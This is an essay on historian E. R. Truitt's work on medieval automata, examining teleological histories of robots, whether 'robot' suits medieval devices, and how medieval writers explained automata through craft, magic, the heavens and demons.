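# E. R. Truitt on medieval automata and the story of progress toward robots and AI

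## How histories of automata become stories of progress

An automaton is a made object that moves, or seems to move, by itself. Greek poets were describing automata almost three thousand years ago, and engineers in Alexandria, the Greek-speaking capital of Egypt, wrote instructions for building them from about the third century BCE. In the Middle Ages, the rulers of Baghdad and Constantinople kept automata in their palaces, including metal birds that sang and metal lions that roared. In *Medieval Robots: Mechanism, Magic, Nature, and Art* (2015), E. R. (Elly) Truitt, a historian of medieval science at the University of Pennsylvania, follows automata from about 800 to 1450. The book focuses on the Latin West, the parts of medieval Europe whose church and learning used Latin.

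Writers today know that automata were followed by factory robots and computers people can talk to, which can lead them to treat everything earlier as preparation. This is called teleological history, from the Greek *telos*, a goal or end, because the writer treats earlier events as if they were heading toward a known later result. For automata, that result is the robot or the thinking machine, and the writer ranks a medieval lion automaton by how closely it resembles one.

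In a 2009 news release, *Elly Truitt and medieval technology*, Bryn Mawr College, where Truitt then taught, wrote that she "tries to transcend modern notions of progress" in her research. Truitt's own words, a line later, are about teaching. She wants students to "withhold judgments about the medieval period", especially about medieval science. Her University of Pennsylvania staff profile, *Elly R. Truitt*, lists "temporality and periodization" among her current subjects, meaning how historians think about time and divide the past into periods. Calling her a critic of teleological history goes further than these sources do. It is an interpretation of her arguments and how she arranges her evidence, and it fits some parts of her work better than others.

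### Cohen's ancestors

In 1963 the British magazine History Today published a clear example of the progress story, *Automata in Myth and Science* by the psychologist John Cohen. The essay opens with the machines of its day: "ultra-rapid computers, pilotless planes, artificial satellites", and whole factories running on their own. The magazine introduced it as tracing "the ancestry of modern automation" back through the inventions of past centuries to "the twilight figures of remote mythology". The picture shows the mechanical duck by the eighteenth-century maker Jacques de Vaucanson, and the caption links even the duck to industry by identifying him as the "inventor of silk-weaving machinery".

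According to its publisher, Cohen's *Human Robots in Myth and Science* (1966) follows the idea of the robot from antiquity to the 1960s and then sketches its likely future. Cohen's later essay, *Human Robots and Computer Art*, begins with creation myths in which God holds the secret of making "'human robots' like ourselves". The magazine's introduction to the essay ends with the twentieth-century computer.

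Historians can reasonably look for a machine's ancestors. Some machines do descend from others, and a historian can show this by finding the book that the later maker read. But an ancestor interests us because of its descendants. Cohen worked backwards from 1963, so he judged what counted as an ancestor from the standpoint of that year.

Truitt later returned to the essay in the same magazine. Her *Mysticism and Machines* opens by warmly crediting Cohen with "beguiling objects and strange stories" that reappear in the 1966 book. She plainly enjoys the same material, but her own work connects the objects differently.

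### Three claims in one story

A story like Cohen's invites a reader to accept three claims together, although each needs its own evidence:

- Techniques improved, so that later makers could do things that earlier makers could not.
- Earlier objects were failed or unfinished versions of later ones.
- History was heading toward the robot.

The division is an analytical one and Truitt does not argue under these headings. Her work still gives a fairly clear answer to each.

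Truitt accepts that techniques improved. She writes in *Surveillance, Companionship, and Entertainment* that makers in the Islamic world "innovated on the designs of the Alexandrian School and created increasingly complex machines", and that people in Latin Europe long lacked the knowledge to make complex machines. Medieval makers drew such comparisons too. Al-Hassani (2021) reports in *Baghdad Clock in Aachen* that Ibn al-Haytham, a scholar born in Basra in 965, designed a water clock because he was frustrated by the inaccuracy of earlier ones, and wrote that there was "none like it before". This was progress by his own standard, and we can recognise it without treating robots as the endpoint.

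Failure is harder to establish, because a historian who calls an object a failed version of something has to show that its maker was attempting to make that thing. For example, the engineer al-Jazari (1136–1206) designed wheeled figures to bring wine to a ruler's guests. In an interview with Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, Truitt pointed out that every ruler of the period already had human servants. A mechanical one was a way of showing off ("What a flex!"). It did not have to be efficient for that purpose, so saving less labour than a modern robot does not make it a failure.

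Whether history was progressing toward the robot depends on who built automata, in what order, and what had to happen for the skill to spread.

### Who built automata, and when

The Alexandrian treatises covered dioramas with moving figures, musical automata and mechanical servants, powered by steam, water and air. Some devices illustrated the physical principles that moved them, while others grew into public spectacles. Ctesibius, who worked in Alexandria in the third century BCE, built a water clock in which a rising float engaged gears and set off falling balls and trumpets.

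In the ninth century CE, scholars at the court of the Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad translated Hellenistic handbooks on automata into Arabic. Makers in the Islamic world later built artificial musicians, mechanical animals, and programmable clocks and fountains. Although they became more skilled, their ideas were not always new. Truitt thinks al-Jazari's wheeled servants echo the ones that wait on the gods in Greek myth.

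In 807 envoys from the caliph Harun al-Rashid brought Charlemagne, the Frankish emperor, a brass water clock. The *Royal Frankish Annals*, a chronicle by Frankish churchmen, says that at the end of each hour little brass balls fell and rang a cymbal, and twelve horsemen stepped out of twelve windows, closing them as they moved. Truitt starts *Medieval Robots* with this clock, which she calls the first mechanical automaton in the Latin West.

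The evidence for the gift is decent but one-sided. Albather (2025), in *Fact or Fable*, notes that Latin writers record it plainly, while Abbasid historians such as al-Tabari write little or nothing about the mission. The Royal Frankish Annals for 807 also report the moon passing in front of Jupiter. Neuhäuser and Neuhäuser (2024), in *Occultation records in the Royal Frankish Annals for A.D. 807*, find the reported date correct by Muslim calendar practice and argue that visitors from Baghdad brought new astronomical knowledge to the Franks. This indirectly supports the gift by making a real embassy more likely, but it is not evidence for the horsemen.

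Some histories of timekeeping judge Harun's clock by later European technology. In a London book of 1866, Edward J. Wood wrote that it "represented the first rudiments of a time-clock" and that it "appears only to have been a water clock". Al-Hassani, who quotes the passage, takes Wood to have seen it as a first step toward modern clocks and watches. Wood's "only" implies that the clock fell short, but its makers in Baghdad had set out to build a water clock, and it becomes a rudiment only when measured against a Victorian timepiece. Praise can rest on the same comparison. Albather calls the clock "a technology centuries ahead of its time", which again implies that it belonged to a later Europe, although makers in Baghdad were able to build it around 800.

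Byzantium, the eastern Roman Empire with its capital at Constantinople, also had court automata. Greek chroniclers attributed some to the emperor Theophilus (829–842) and reported that his successor, Michael III, destroyed them. In an interview with Penn Today, Truitt described tracing one type of object that appears in Baghdad and Samarra, at a time when a Byzantine envoy is known to have visited, and then a little later in the Byzantine Empire. That would mean Constantinople was the borrower, but the exchange may have been more complicated. The Leiden Medievalists Blog's *Robots at a medieval court* quotes an account of an ambassador in Baghdad who was amazed by whistling silver birds on a silver tree. It suggests that his amazement may be overstated, since Constantinople had had automata since at least the reign of Leo VI (886–912).

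Latin makers came last, and Truitt dates their ability to build or reproduce such objects to the late thirteenth century. That date is not quite firm, since the reviewer Stefano Gulizia (2016) credits Gerbert, a scholar at Reims in the late tenth century, with a striking mechanical clock and a pair of hydraulic organs. But the earliest surviving object in Truitt's survey, a mechanical rooster from Strasbourg, dates only from 1350. French poets were describing automata well before Truitt's date for the artisans. In a version of the *Aeneid* from about 1160, a golden archer guards a tomb, and in the *Roman de Troie*, from about five years later, golden figures watch the Trojan court for bad manners.

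### The emperor's throne

In 949 Berengar II of Italy needed an envoy to Constantinople. According to the introduction to *The Works Of Liudprand Of Cremona*, he persuaded the stepfather of a young man named Liudprand to pay for the trip by arguing that it would teach the boy Greek. Liudprand, later a bishop, wrote the best-known description of the automata around the emperor's seat, the so-called Throne of Solomon.

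*Byzantine automata* (Pearse, 2010) quotes Liudprand's account in Cyril Mango's translation. In front of the throne stood a gilded bronze tree filled with bronze birds, which made the cries of their different species. Lions of bronze or gilded wood flanked the seat, beating the ground with their tails and roaring. Liudprand came in leaning on the shoulders of two eunuchs, and claims to have felt "neither fear nor astonishment". He prostrated himself three times. When he looked up, the emperor had risen from a moderate height to near the ceiling and was wearing different clothes. Liudprand could not work out how the emperor had been lifted, but guessed that it was done with a machine like those that raise the timbers of a wine press.

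The mechanical throne was very effective at court because it lifted the emperor far above a foreign envoy while the envoy had his face to the floor. Its lions will seem limited to a writer who wants a forerunner of the robot, since they only roar and thump on the spot. Gulizia observes that the Byzantines' own handbook of court ceremony contains no expression of wonder at the throne and no technical explanation of it. Gulizia also thinks that Liudprand feigned his calm, helped by what earlier visitors had told him.

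The wine press is the detail that fits worst with a story of slow awakening. Liudprand easily imagined a concealed machine, and the one he thought of was used at home every autumn. But he could guess how a hoist worked without knowing how to make a bronze lion roar. More than three hundred years passed before makers in Latin Europe could build anything comparable, because they lacked the training and books that other people had.

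### The missing millennium

In chronological order, these dates do not form a single line of progress. The skill was in Alexandria, then in Baghdad and Constantinople. For most of the period, the region that would later produce the Industrial Revolution received such devices as gifts and told stories about them. Makers also lost ground. Michael III destroyed his predecessor's automata. In China, Su Song's great astronomical clock of the 1090s, with puppets that came out to announce the hours, ran until 1126, when it was taken down and moved to another city, where it worked for only a few more years.

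Despite the detours, the machines of 1900 were better than those of 900 wherever one looks, but this shows only that techniques improved. To show that history was heading toward a particular outcome, a defender of the progress story would need to explain why that outcome had to happen. The craft was shaped by events such as embassies, translations and a caliph's choice of present, any of which might have gone differently.

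Histories that present automata as a story of progress usually preserve that story by leaving out the medieval period. Truitt calls this gap the "missing millennium", the thousand years or so between the automata of the ancient world and those of early modern Europe. In Baghdad, it was one of the busiest periods that automaton-making had known. Reviewing *Medieval Robots*, Robin Wharton (2016) describes the history of technology with those centuries restored as one that "originates in the East and only gradually migrates Westward".

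Other historians had already rejected the story of progress, mostly in work on the eighteenth century. Gulizia criticizes the assumption that there has always been a large public for robots and androids, with the same anxieties about artificial life that industrial societies have, and he names four scholars whose studies "avoid precisely this kind of teleology". Simon Schaffer treated automata as commercial goods, tied to ideas about social hierarchy and economics. Minsoo Kang traced how their meaning shifted in intellectual history and literature. Jessica Riskin argued that eighteenth-century automata gave their makers real knowledge of anatomy. Adelheid Voskuhl argued that the mechanical women of the Jaquet-Droz and Roentgen workshops reproduced bodily practices that had political and even sentimental meaning in their own time. Still, there is a strong temptation to describe automata in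 terms of what came later. Riskin's popular essay *Frolicsome Engines*, for example, is subtitled "The Long Prehistory of Artificial Intelligence".

Truitt's book also describes change in one direction. Wharton quotes her on a "transition from magical to mechanical" in how Latin writers imagined automata between the late twelfth century and the early fifteenth. This change has a stated period and causes that can be checked, including the growth of craft guilds. It was not simply an advance, because the guilds stopped sharing what they knew about machines as they grew stronger in the fourteenth century.

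The last chapter is easier to read as a story of progress. In it, Truitt moves from medieval clocks to the seventeenth-century philosophers Thomas Hobbes and Robert Boyle, and to mechanism, the practice of explaining bodies or the universe by comparing them to machines. Gulizia finds the jump abrupt and warns that it may make medieval automata look "more modern than they are". At least one reader took the book that way. *Paleotechnic Machines in the Middle Ages*, a review in Origins, says that medieval robots mattered because they "inspired early modern understandings of the natural world", which makes their importance depend on what came after. The same review quotes Truitt as saying that the turn toward mechanism "stretches back to antiquity". She seems to be arguing against the idea that modern thought began from nothing in the seventeenth century. Her correction of the date is persuasive,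 but it still leaves a line of development leading to modernity, with an earlier starting point.

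## Whether medieval automata should be called robots

The word "robot", in the sense of an artificial worker, comes from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920, about 470 years after the period covered by *Medieval Robots* ends. Historians call this anachronism, which means describing a past thing through a word or idea that its own time did not have. Truitt knowingly uses "robot" in the title and throughout the book. In her introduction, *The Persistence of Robots* (2015), she traces the word to Čapek. She adds that "automaton" came into popular use only in the sixteenth century, after François Rabelais used it in his comic novel *Gargantua*, and that medieval writers had no fixed term for automata.

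The alternatives to "robot" have similar problems. "Automaton" is a Greek word, but people in the medieval Latin West did not regularly use it for such things. "Android" arrived later still. According to *robot / android* (2025), a history of the two words, it was in English by 1657, in a translated book on magic that discusses the "Androides" supposedly made by the thirteenth-century scholar Albertus Magnus.

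Arabic writers had a better term for such machines. Balafrej (2022), in *Automated Slaves, Ambivalent Images, and Noneffective Machines in Al-Jazari's Compendium*, explains that forty-six of the fifty *ḥiyal*, or contrivances, in al-Jazari's treatise are *ḥiyal mutaḥarrika*, moving or self-moving machines. But only half of the fifty include human figures, so the Arabic term does not pick out the group that interests Truitt either.

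### What Truitt counts as an automaton

Truitt therefore supplies her own definition. The object must move or sustain itself, or appear to, and it must imitate a natural form, such as a person or an animal.

Truitt's category of automata is much broader than the modern word "robot". *Y a-t-il des robots au XVIIe siècle ?* (Robin 2011) quotes the French dictionary *Le Petit Robert*, which defines a robot as a machine of human appearance that can move and act. Truitt's automata need not be machines. They can run on magic or exist only in a poem, and they need not do anything useful. Her category is narrower in one respect, because it requires the imitation of a natural form. That excludes a welding arm in a car factory and the automatic traffic signals that Londoners called "robots" in 1930.

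One of al-Jazari's cupbearers meets both criteria easily. As *The automaton of a slave girl holding a glass of wine* (2018) explains, wine drips from a reservoir above a cupboard into a tipping bucket. The bucket fills in seven and a half minutes, then tips all the wine into a glass in the figure's right hand. The weight of the wine lowers the hand, which lifts a rod that held the figure in place. She rolls down a slope and pushes open the cupboard door with her left hand, which holds a towel. The king drinks, can wipe his mouth on the towel, then puts the glass back and pushes her up the slope until she locks into position. She comes out again seven and a half minutes later, whether or not he wants more wine.

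Hector's preserved corpse is a stranger case. In one medieval version of the Troy story, a hydraulic system helps the hero's body sit as though alive. The body stays in place, so it meets Truitt's first criterion only because that criterion includes things that seem to sustain themselves. The second criterion is awkward here because a corpse already has a human form and doesn't need to imitate one, but it fits if the embalmers are imitating life. The book's illustrations show how broad the group is. In the list of captions on the Art History Publication Initiative's *Medieval Robots* page, a body that physicians have opened and put on display in gold comes directly before al-Jazari's cupbearer.

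A plain water clock runs by itself for hours but resembles no living thing, so it falls outside Truitt's group. The clock that Harun al-Rashid sent to Charlemagne is included because of its twelve horsemen, though it would keep the same time without them.

The definition also excludes a device that did a servant's job. Al-Jazari's patron, an Artuqid prince who ruled from what is now Diyarbakır in Turkey, disliked having a servant or slave-girl pour water over his hands before prayer, so al-Jazari designed an automatic pitcher to do it. Because the device is shaped like a pitcher, it fails Truitt's second criterion for an automaton, although it replaces a servant's work more directly than a metal songbird does. Her criteria are about how objects look and behave, whereas Čapek's word "robot" was about work.

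### Artificial slaves

The Czech *robota* meant forced labour of the kind serfs owed, and English writers were using "robot" for that system by the early nineteenth century. Čapek first considered calling his artificial workers *Laboři*, but found it too literal. According to his 1933 account, reprinted in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), he asked his brother Josef, who suggested *Roboti*.

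This original meaning is the strongest reason for applying the word to the distant past. "Thousands of years before Karel Čapek introduced the term", Truitt writes, artificial slaves appear in Homer. The golden handmaidens who help the smith-god Hephaestus can move, perceive, judge and speak. Truitt adds the Phaeacian ships of the *Odyssey*, which steer themselves and obey their captains perfectly, and Talos, the bronze giant who guards Crete. All of them serve someone more powerful, and she says that even those with minds "lack autonomy".

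Truitt places al-Jazari's wheeled servants in the same tradition. In the interview with Omnia, she said that people imagined and built such objects in societies where enslaved people worked as attendants, courtiers, soldiers and labourers. She traced the impulse partly to "a desire to have total control over something that can serve you".

Al-Jazari's vocabulary supports her. Balafrej counts nine devices whose figures al-Jazari labels with words for unfree people, generally *ghulām* for a male slave and *jāriya* for a female one. In his musical boat, a hidden waterwheel moves the sailor and the enslaved musicians while the king and his companions sit still. Aristotle had linked automata to slavery much earlier, calling the slave "animate equipment" and observing that nobody would need slaves if automata existed.

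It is unclear whether al-Jazari's machines replaced any slaves. Balafrej quotes Truitt's description of medieval automata as fantasies of "perfectly obedient servants" but only partly accepts it. Al-Jazari's instructions call at least nine times for a real servant to carry a device in or set it going. For example, a *ghulām* had to bring the pitcher, put it on its pedestal and stand aside. Another hand-washing device took the form of a metal slave, but a living slave had to carry it in and raise its right hand to open the valve. None of the machines survives, so we also have only al-Jazari's word that he built them.

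Balafrej also objects that a court slave was not simply a tool that a machine could replace. Serving wine at court was a skilled post. According to an eleventh-century Persian book on government, a slave could not become a cupbearer before the sixth year of service, and the most skilled and loyal slaves might eventually govern a province. Balafrej still describes enslavement as violent and dehumanizing.

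These points limit Truitt's comparison but do not refute it. She is mostly describing what rulers and poets wanted, and Balafrej agrees that the prince may well have wanted mechanical equivalents of his slaves. But "artificial slave" is too strong a description of what the devices did.

The stories also unfold differently. Čapek's robots replace human workers and then revolt. Their leader, Radius, says "I don't want any master" in a scene that Jordan quotes in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. The perfect servants in Truitt's essay never complain or "agitate for freedoms", which is how the makers of Čapek's robots expected their product to behave.

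### What modern readers hear

Few English speakers now associate the word "robot" with forced labour. They are more likely to think of electronics, programming and factories, none of which existed in its modern form at a medieval court.

Čapek hated how the meaning of "robot" changed. In a 1935 newspaper column, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), he protested that his robots "were not mechanisms". He had been thinking of chemistry and imagined a new organic substance that behaved like living matter. The public preferred robots with metal limbs and cogwheels, and he ended by claiming "the honor that he was defeated".

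A defender of Truitt's title could point out from this column that metal and electronics are later additions to the word "robot", but readers go by what a word means now. The argument also doesn't apply to mass production, which was part of the play from the beginning. The opening stage direction calls for windows that look onto endless rows of factory buildings, whereas al-Jazari was designing for a prince's table.

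It is less clear whether medieval automata were programmed. Elices (2020), in *Medieval robots?*, writes that al-Jazari's fountains "could be programmed to switch on and off". This is reasonable if programming means arranging in advance what a machine will do. In that sense, the size of a bucket and the speed of a drip make up the cupbearer's program.

A more serious objection is that "robot" groups together machines with different relations to people. Robin cites the philosopher Jean-Pierre Séris, who distinguished three types of automaton and thought none could be reduced to another. Automata made from antiquity through the Enlightenment only gave the illusion of what they imitated. Industrial ones took over a human worker's job, and those in a computerised cockpit operate in constant exchange with a person. Al-Jazari's hand-washing slave fits the first type very well. Balafrej points out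 that it never tips its pitcher, which works as a small fountain, so the figure is largely a casing. The cupbearer fits less well, because she does deliver a drink.

In a later article, *Instrumental Jawārī* (2023), Balafrej warns that treating such figures as "proto-robotic" risks "reinscribing modern biases", including the habit of seeing machines as neutral, useful objects. The warning applies most directly to the prefix "proto-", which makes the medieval object an early stage of something else. Calling the object a "robot" does not have to imply this.

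Truitt's definition partly answers this objection. Readers who learn that an embalmed hero can count as an automaton will stop picturing circuits. But the definition only establishes which objects belong to the group. It does not explain why they should share a name with factory machinery, and it does not help someone who sees only the book's cover.

Her popular writing omits the definition. In the essay on Homer she writes of "golden killer robots guarding a bridge in India" and applies "AI" to the ancient world. Bryn Mawr College reported that The Atlantic cited another of her essays, on the emperor's roaring lions, in an article called "What is a Robot?" Readers of these pieces have to rely on the modern meaning of the word. In the Homer essay she does identify a common feature, service to the powerful, but this differs from the test in her book. By the essay's test, the prince's pitcher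 would qualify but Hector's corpse would not.

### Comparison and descent

Whether the anachronism does any harm depends on why a writer uses the word. A writer who uses "robot" to make a comparison is saying that an old object shares some feature with modern robots, such as being built to serve. To justify the comparison, a historian has to find that feature in both. The comparison would hold even if no modern engineer had ever heard of al-Jazari.

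If calling medieval automata robots means that modern robots descend from them, the historian needs to show a chain of books, machines or makers connecting the two. Part of such a chain exists, since al-Jazari acknowledged his debt to the Banu Musa, ninth-century brothers whose designs informed his fountains and trick vessels. Gulizia notes that Truitt only tentatively suggests that al-Jazari's work influenced the drawings of Villard de Honnecourt, a thirteenth-century engineer. The link to Čapek is weaker still, because he said he took his robots from chemistry and rejected the mechanical kind with "outright horror".

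Comparisons can also involve judging past objects by modern standards. In Rorotoko's *Who first imagined robots?*, Adrienne Mayor, who wrote *Gods and Robots*, says that Hesiod's description of Talos, a bronze giant, fulfils "modern definitions of 'robot'". Truitt built her definition around the medieval material, so a metal bird does not have to meet a later standard to fit it.

Some people still treat medieval automata as the ancestors of robots. The summary of an interview with Truitt on the New Books Network refers to "C-3PO's medieval forebears", after the golden android in *Star Wars*. An essay on Brewminate, *Ancient dreams of intelligent machines*, uses her book for the medieval part of a 3,000-year history. According to the essay, Byzantium and the Arab world "preserved the mechanical arts" after the West had lost them, which makes it sound as if Baghdad only stored existing knowledge.

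Truitt's wording sometimes encourages this. She connects al-Jazari's servants and the killer sentries of romance with surveillance, and describes them as "foreshadowing" a common later use of robots and AI. A lecture announcement that the blog *frau welt* (2015) reposted attributes to her the sentence "Medieval robots are the hidden past of our robotic present". That may be publicity copy, but it is hard to read as only a comparison. The title of her introduction, "The Persistence of Robots", also suggests one thing lasting through time, although its subtitle, "An Archaeology of Automata", suggests studying the machines of one period without assuming that later ones developed from them.

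The word "robot" is easier to defend in the book than in the essays, because Truitt defines it first and her examples, which include corpses and songbirds, regularly show the reader how odd the group is. In the essays, a sentence explaining that "robot" means an artificial servant, whatever it is made of, would have kept the comparison with Čapek and made readers less likely to see medieval automata as ancestors of modern robots.

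## Magic, nature and art as explanations of how automata worked

Medieval writers often explain an automaton by a star or a demon, where a modern reader would expect a motor. Truitt treats magic as an explanation in its own right, not as a misunderstanding of machinery. The New Books Network introduces its interview with her by quoting a different view, a law by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." On that view, people explain things by magic only until they learn some engineering. In a Bryn Mawr College news release, Truitt said that slipping into the twelfth century felt like second nature to her, and that from there her own "21st-century assumptions may seem equally peculiar".

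### Five kinds of cause

Medieval writers had at least five ways to explain a moving statue:

- Craft. An artisan could use water, wind, weights and ropes. Liudprand assumed something like this when he compared the emperor's throne to a wine press.
- The hidden powers of natural things. A magnet attracts iron without any visible cause, and natural philosophers, who studied nature largely through texts, believed that many plants and stones had powers of this kind.
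- The heavens. The planets influenced things on earth, so someone trained in astral science, the study of the heavens and their effects, could make an object at the moment when that influence was right.
- Demons. Theologians thought that demons knew nature far better than people did, but could not work true miracles.
- God. A miracle needed no technical skill from anyone.

Hidden powers and demons both belonged to the preternatural, which lay outside the usual course of nature but fell short of a divine miracle.

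Truitt argues in *Medieval Robots* that these causes differed in kind and that writers turned to some more often than others, but that magical and demonic causes remained "equally plausible". Writers who attributed an automaton to a demon meant a different sort of agent, not a vaguely understood mechanism, and theologians had firm views on what demons could do.

The stories support her, because poets often combined causes. In *Aymeri de Narbonne*, an Old French epic that Gulizia mentions, the caliph in Cairo owns a magical tree with artificial birds made by necromancy and powered by wind. The poet could already explain what powered the birds, so he had little need of magic merely to make up for missing engineering.

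Poets also explained similar objects in different ways. In *Fictions of life and death* (2010), Truitt describes two romances with statues of absent women. In *Floire et Blancheflor* (c. 1150–1170), a king builds a false tomb for a girl who is still alive and puts marble statues of her and her lover on it. When air moves inside the tomb, the statues kiss and speak "by magic". In Thomas of Britain's *Tristran* (c. 1160–80), the hero hires goldsmiths to make a statue of Queen Ysolt. The statue has a coffer of herbs in place of a heart, and tubes carry scented air from it to the mouth. Only fragments of Thomas's poem survive, and the full episode comes from an Old Norse translation of 1226. The translation is still more than sixty years older than the first automata Truitt finds in Latin Europe.

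### The palace that turned

The *Voyage de Charlemagne*, a French poem from the mid-twelfth century, combines several of these causes in one episode. Charlemagne and his barons visit King Hugo in Constantinople. Wind from the sea strikes Hugo's palace and turns the whole building like a cartwheel, while two copper figures sound their horns. The Franks fall to the ground.

The wind supplies the force, but the builder had to know how the heavens move to make the palace turn like them. Gulizia explains that the palace imitates the "lofty secrets" of astral science, which Byzantine clerics practised.

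Charlemagne eventually gains the upper hand through a miracle, worked by a relic from the Patriarch of Jerusalem. The poet clearly ranks this miracle, which needs only God's help, above Hugo's palace, with its reliance on copper, wind and educated clerics. But the palace really does make the Franks fall over.

### Why the makers were scholars

The mechanical arts, or practical crafts, ranked lowest in the medieval order of knowledge, so it is odd that poets and chroniclers so often credited scholars with making automata. Gulizia quotes Truitt on the mismatch between objects that "evoke lowly artisanal craft" and makers who are "highly learned men".

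A smith could cast a statue, but his training did not cover planets or demons. The four golden figures in Benoît de Sainte-Maure's *Roman de Troie* (c. 1165) needed a maker who had studied more than metalwork. The figures, in the form of two young women and two young men, stand in the Alabaster Chamber of the Trojan court. In the interview with Omnia, Truitt explained that they check everyone's clothing, bearing and even thoughts. Her favourite uses secret hand signals to tell each person what to change. This reassures courtiers that they will avoid a faux pas, and rulers that nobody is plotting against them.

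Benoît attributes the figures to three learned poets who knew a great deal of *nigromance*, or magic that called on demons. He gives no mechanical explanation, and no system of weights would account for a statue that knows what a courtier is thinking. His explanation was not unusual. Collette (2024), in a thesis on marvellous machines in twelfth- and thirteenth-century literature, also finds copper men built by *nigromance*, along with flying machines and instruments that play themselves.

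Other stories were about real scholars. Gerbert of Aurillac, who became Pope Sylvester II and died in 1003, was an expert in the mathematical subjects. In *984*, Qandil and König (2021) use three letters that he exchanged with other churchmen in the year 984 to trace a wider movement of knowledge from the Arabic-Islamic world into Latin Europe. The letters mention manuscripts on arithmetic and astronomy.

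Around 1125, the English historian William of Malmesbury wrote that Gerbert had made a statue's head "by a certain inspection of the stars", when every planet was just beginning its course. The head spoke only when spoken to, and always truthfully answered yes or no. Gerbert asked it whether he would be pope. Beach Combing (2018), in *Gerbert and a Tenth-Century Robot?*, quotes the passage and mocks modern authors who credit Gerbert with a walking, talking machine, since the head has no mechanical parts or legs.

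In William of Malmesbury's legend, Gerbert's talking head works because he cast it at the right moment, which only an astronomer could have known. In *Celestial Divination and Arabic Science in Twelfth-Century England* (2012), Truitt uses the legend to show how much Arabic science had reached England by William's time. This argument holds whether or not Gerbert actually made a head.

Suspicion of scholars also played a part. William admitted that some readers would take the story for fiction, because ordinary people liked to say that any outstanding scholar talked with the devil. Gerbert's reputation as a sorcerer also had political uses, since it went back to an attack on the papacy from about 1085.

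In a story about the friar Albertus Magnus, the characters disagree about what makes a statue talk. In an Italian version from the 1370s, Albertus makes the metal statue by following the courses of the planets. Another friar hears it, takes it for an evil idol worked by a demon, and smashes it. Albertus tells him that he cannot make another for 30,000 years, because the planet he relied on will not return to its place before then. Neither friar mentions clockwork, although Strasbourg already had a mechanical clock with moving figures.

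The English poet John Gower told a similar tale about Robert Grosseteste, a thirteenth-century bishop, who worked for seven years on a prophetic brass head and lost it through half a minute's neglect. A reviewer in an online bibliography of Gower scholarship thought Truitt gave too little evidence for her reading of the tale.

### Hector's body in three tellings

Truitt (2009), in *The Virtues of Balm in Late Medieval Literature*, compares three writers' descriptions of Hector's corpse. The descriptions span about 250 years and the later two rework earlier versions, so they are a good place to check whether mechanical explanation was replacing magic.

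In Benoît's poem, the Trojans wash Hector's body seven times in white wine and herbs, remove the organs and fill it with balm, a fragrant resin. "Wise masters" and "doctors" then seat him with his feet in two vessels of balm and aloe. Two golden tubes run from the vessels to his nose and carry the scent and power of the balm into his body.

Guido delle Colonne, a jurist from Messina, retold the story in Latin prose between about 1272 and 1287. In his version, craftsmen put a vase of balsam into an opening in Hector's head. The liquid flows down past the eyes and nostrils to the gums and teeth, until the whole face seems to bloom. A second vase stands at his feet. Guido also worries about the smell, which was a practical concern, since even the bodies of the most powerful people could rot in public. When the churchman Jacques de Vitry reached Perugia the day after Pope Innocent III died in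 1216, he found the body lying in the cathedral, robbed of its clothes and already putrid.

In John Lydgate's *Troy Book* (c. 1412–1420), hidden golden tubes run along the nerves and sinews to every limb of Hector's body. Balm flows down from an urn at his head, while the scent of balm and mint rises from a vial at his feet. Truitt interprets the two currents as an imitation of breathing. Lydgate compares the effect to a vegetable soul, which in medieval thought gave plants life without feeling, so Hector looks alive in the way that a rose is alive.

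Mechanical explanation becomes more prominent in that the engineering grows more elaborate with each version and Lydgate's makers are "crafty maisteres" rather than doctors. But Benoît's version already has golden tubes, and Lydgate's tubes would have no effect without the balm. Truitt calls Lydgate's apparatus an "artificial/natural hybrid system".

Balm was a reasonable preservative by the science of the time. Aristotle taught that a body decays when it loses its own heat, and medieval writers classed balm as hot. Hildegard of Bingen, a twelfth-century abbess who wrote on medicine, said that it kept corpses from putrefying for a while. Buyers could test it, since pure balm curdled milk and left no stain on wool. Some travel writers said that balsam grew only near Cairo, by a spring where Mary had washed the infant Jesus's clothes. The liquid in Lydgate's tubes therefore had a natural power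 and, for some readers, a divine origin. Craft had become a larger part of the explanation, but it had not replaced the other causes.

### Monkeys and a rooster

The earliest automata that Truitt finds in Latin Europe stood in the park of Hesdin, a castle in northern France that belonged to the counts of Artois. In *The Garden of Earthly Delights*, Truitt (2010) reconstructs them from household accounts. Count Robert II had the park built in the 1290s, after seven years in Sicily. It included mechanized fountains, an organ worked by bellows and a bridge with six groups of mechanical monkeys covered in badger skin.

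Robert's daughter Mahaut, countess from 1302 to 1329, spent heavily on upkeep. A bill from 1304 covers 300 nails for putting new skins on the monkeys. In 1314 workers gave the monkeys horns, which made them look like satyrs or demons, and repaired gilded wooden birds that spouted water. A year later they added a gesturing king to the birds. Jacques de Boulogne, a trained painter, was in charge from about 1310. He earned two sous a day and a yearly rent of ten pounds as master of the castle's "engiens", its mechanical devices.

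Craftsmen certainly built the park, but the clerks who kept the accounts did not explain how the figures moved, so some of the mechanisms are Truitt's inference. She thinks that weights probably drove the monkeys, though hidden people could have worked them, and that water may have moved the king.

There is less doubt about the astronomical clock in Strasbourg Cathedral, which according to Origins dates from 1352–1354. A mechanical rooster flapped its wings and crowed, and figures of the three kings bowed before the Virgin Mary. An astrolabe dial showed the positions of heavenly bodies. The clock's makers used weights and gears instead of the sea wind that King Hugo had used, but they also needed astral science.

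### Whether this is another story of progress

Arranged by date, the romances of the 1160s, the accounts from Hesdin and the Strasbourg clock look like an advance from magic to clockwork. Besson (2018), in *Les automates médiévaux, entre science & magie*, approves of the part of Truitt's book where automata move from texts to real mechanisms and their makers change from magicians to artisans. He adds that medieval work on hydraulics and mechanics would have its full effect in the Industrial Revolution. He also complains that the pages on embalming stray from the subject and that the chapter on clocks comes late and is too short. These complaints make most sense if automata are early machines, but under Truitt's definition embalmed corpses belong in the book as much as clocks do.

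Some of the apparent change may come from the type of document, since most of the magic is in romances and most of the craft is in household accounts. A clerk at Hesdin had to record the price of nails and would have had no reason to mention demons, whatever he believed about them. The three versions of Hector's body are a fairer test because all are literary retellings, and the change across them is real but modest.

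Gulizia's objection to the last chapter, which jumps ahead to Hobbes and Boyle, is harder to dismiss. In *Leviathan* (1651) Hobbes asked why automata driven by springs and wheels should not have "an artificial life", and Boyle compared the universe to the clock at Strasbourg. Gulizia would begin with diplomacy instead, to keep medieval automata from looking too modern. He prefers this approach because he thinks Truitt's main sources for the clocks, including the chronicler Jean Froissart, show automata as part of a culture of lavish gifts between courts.

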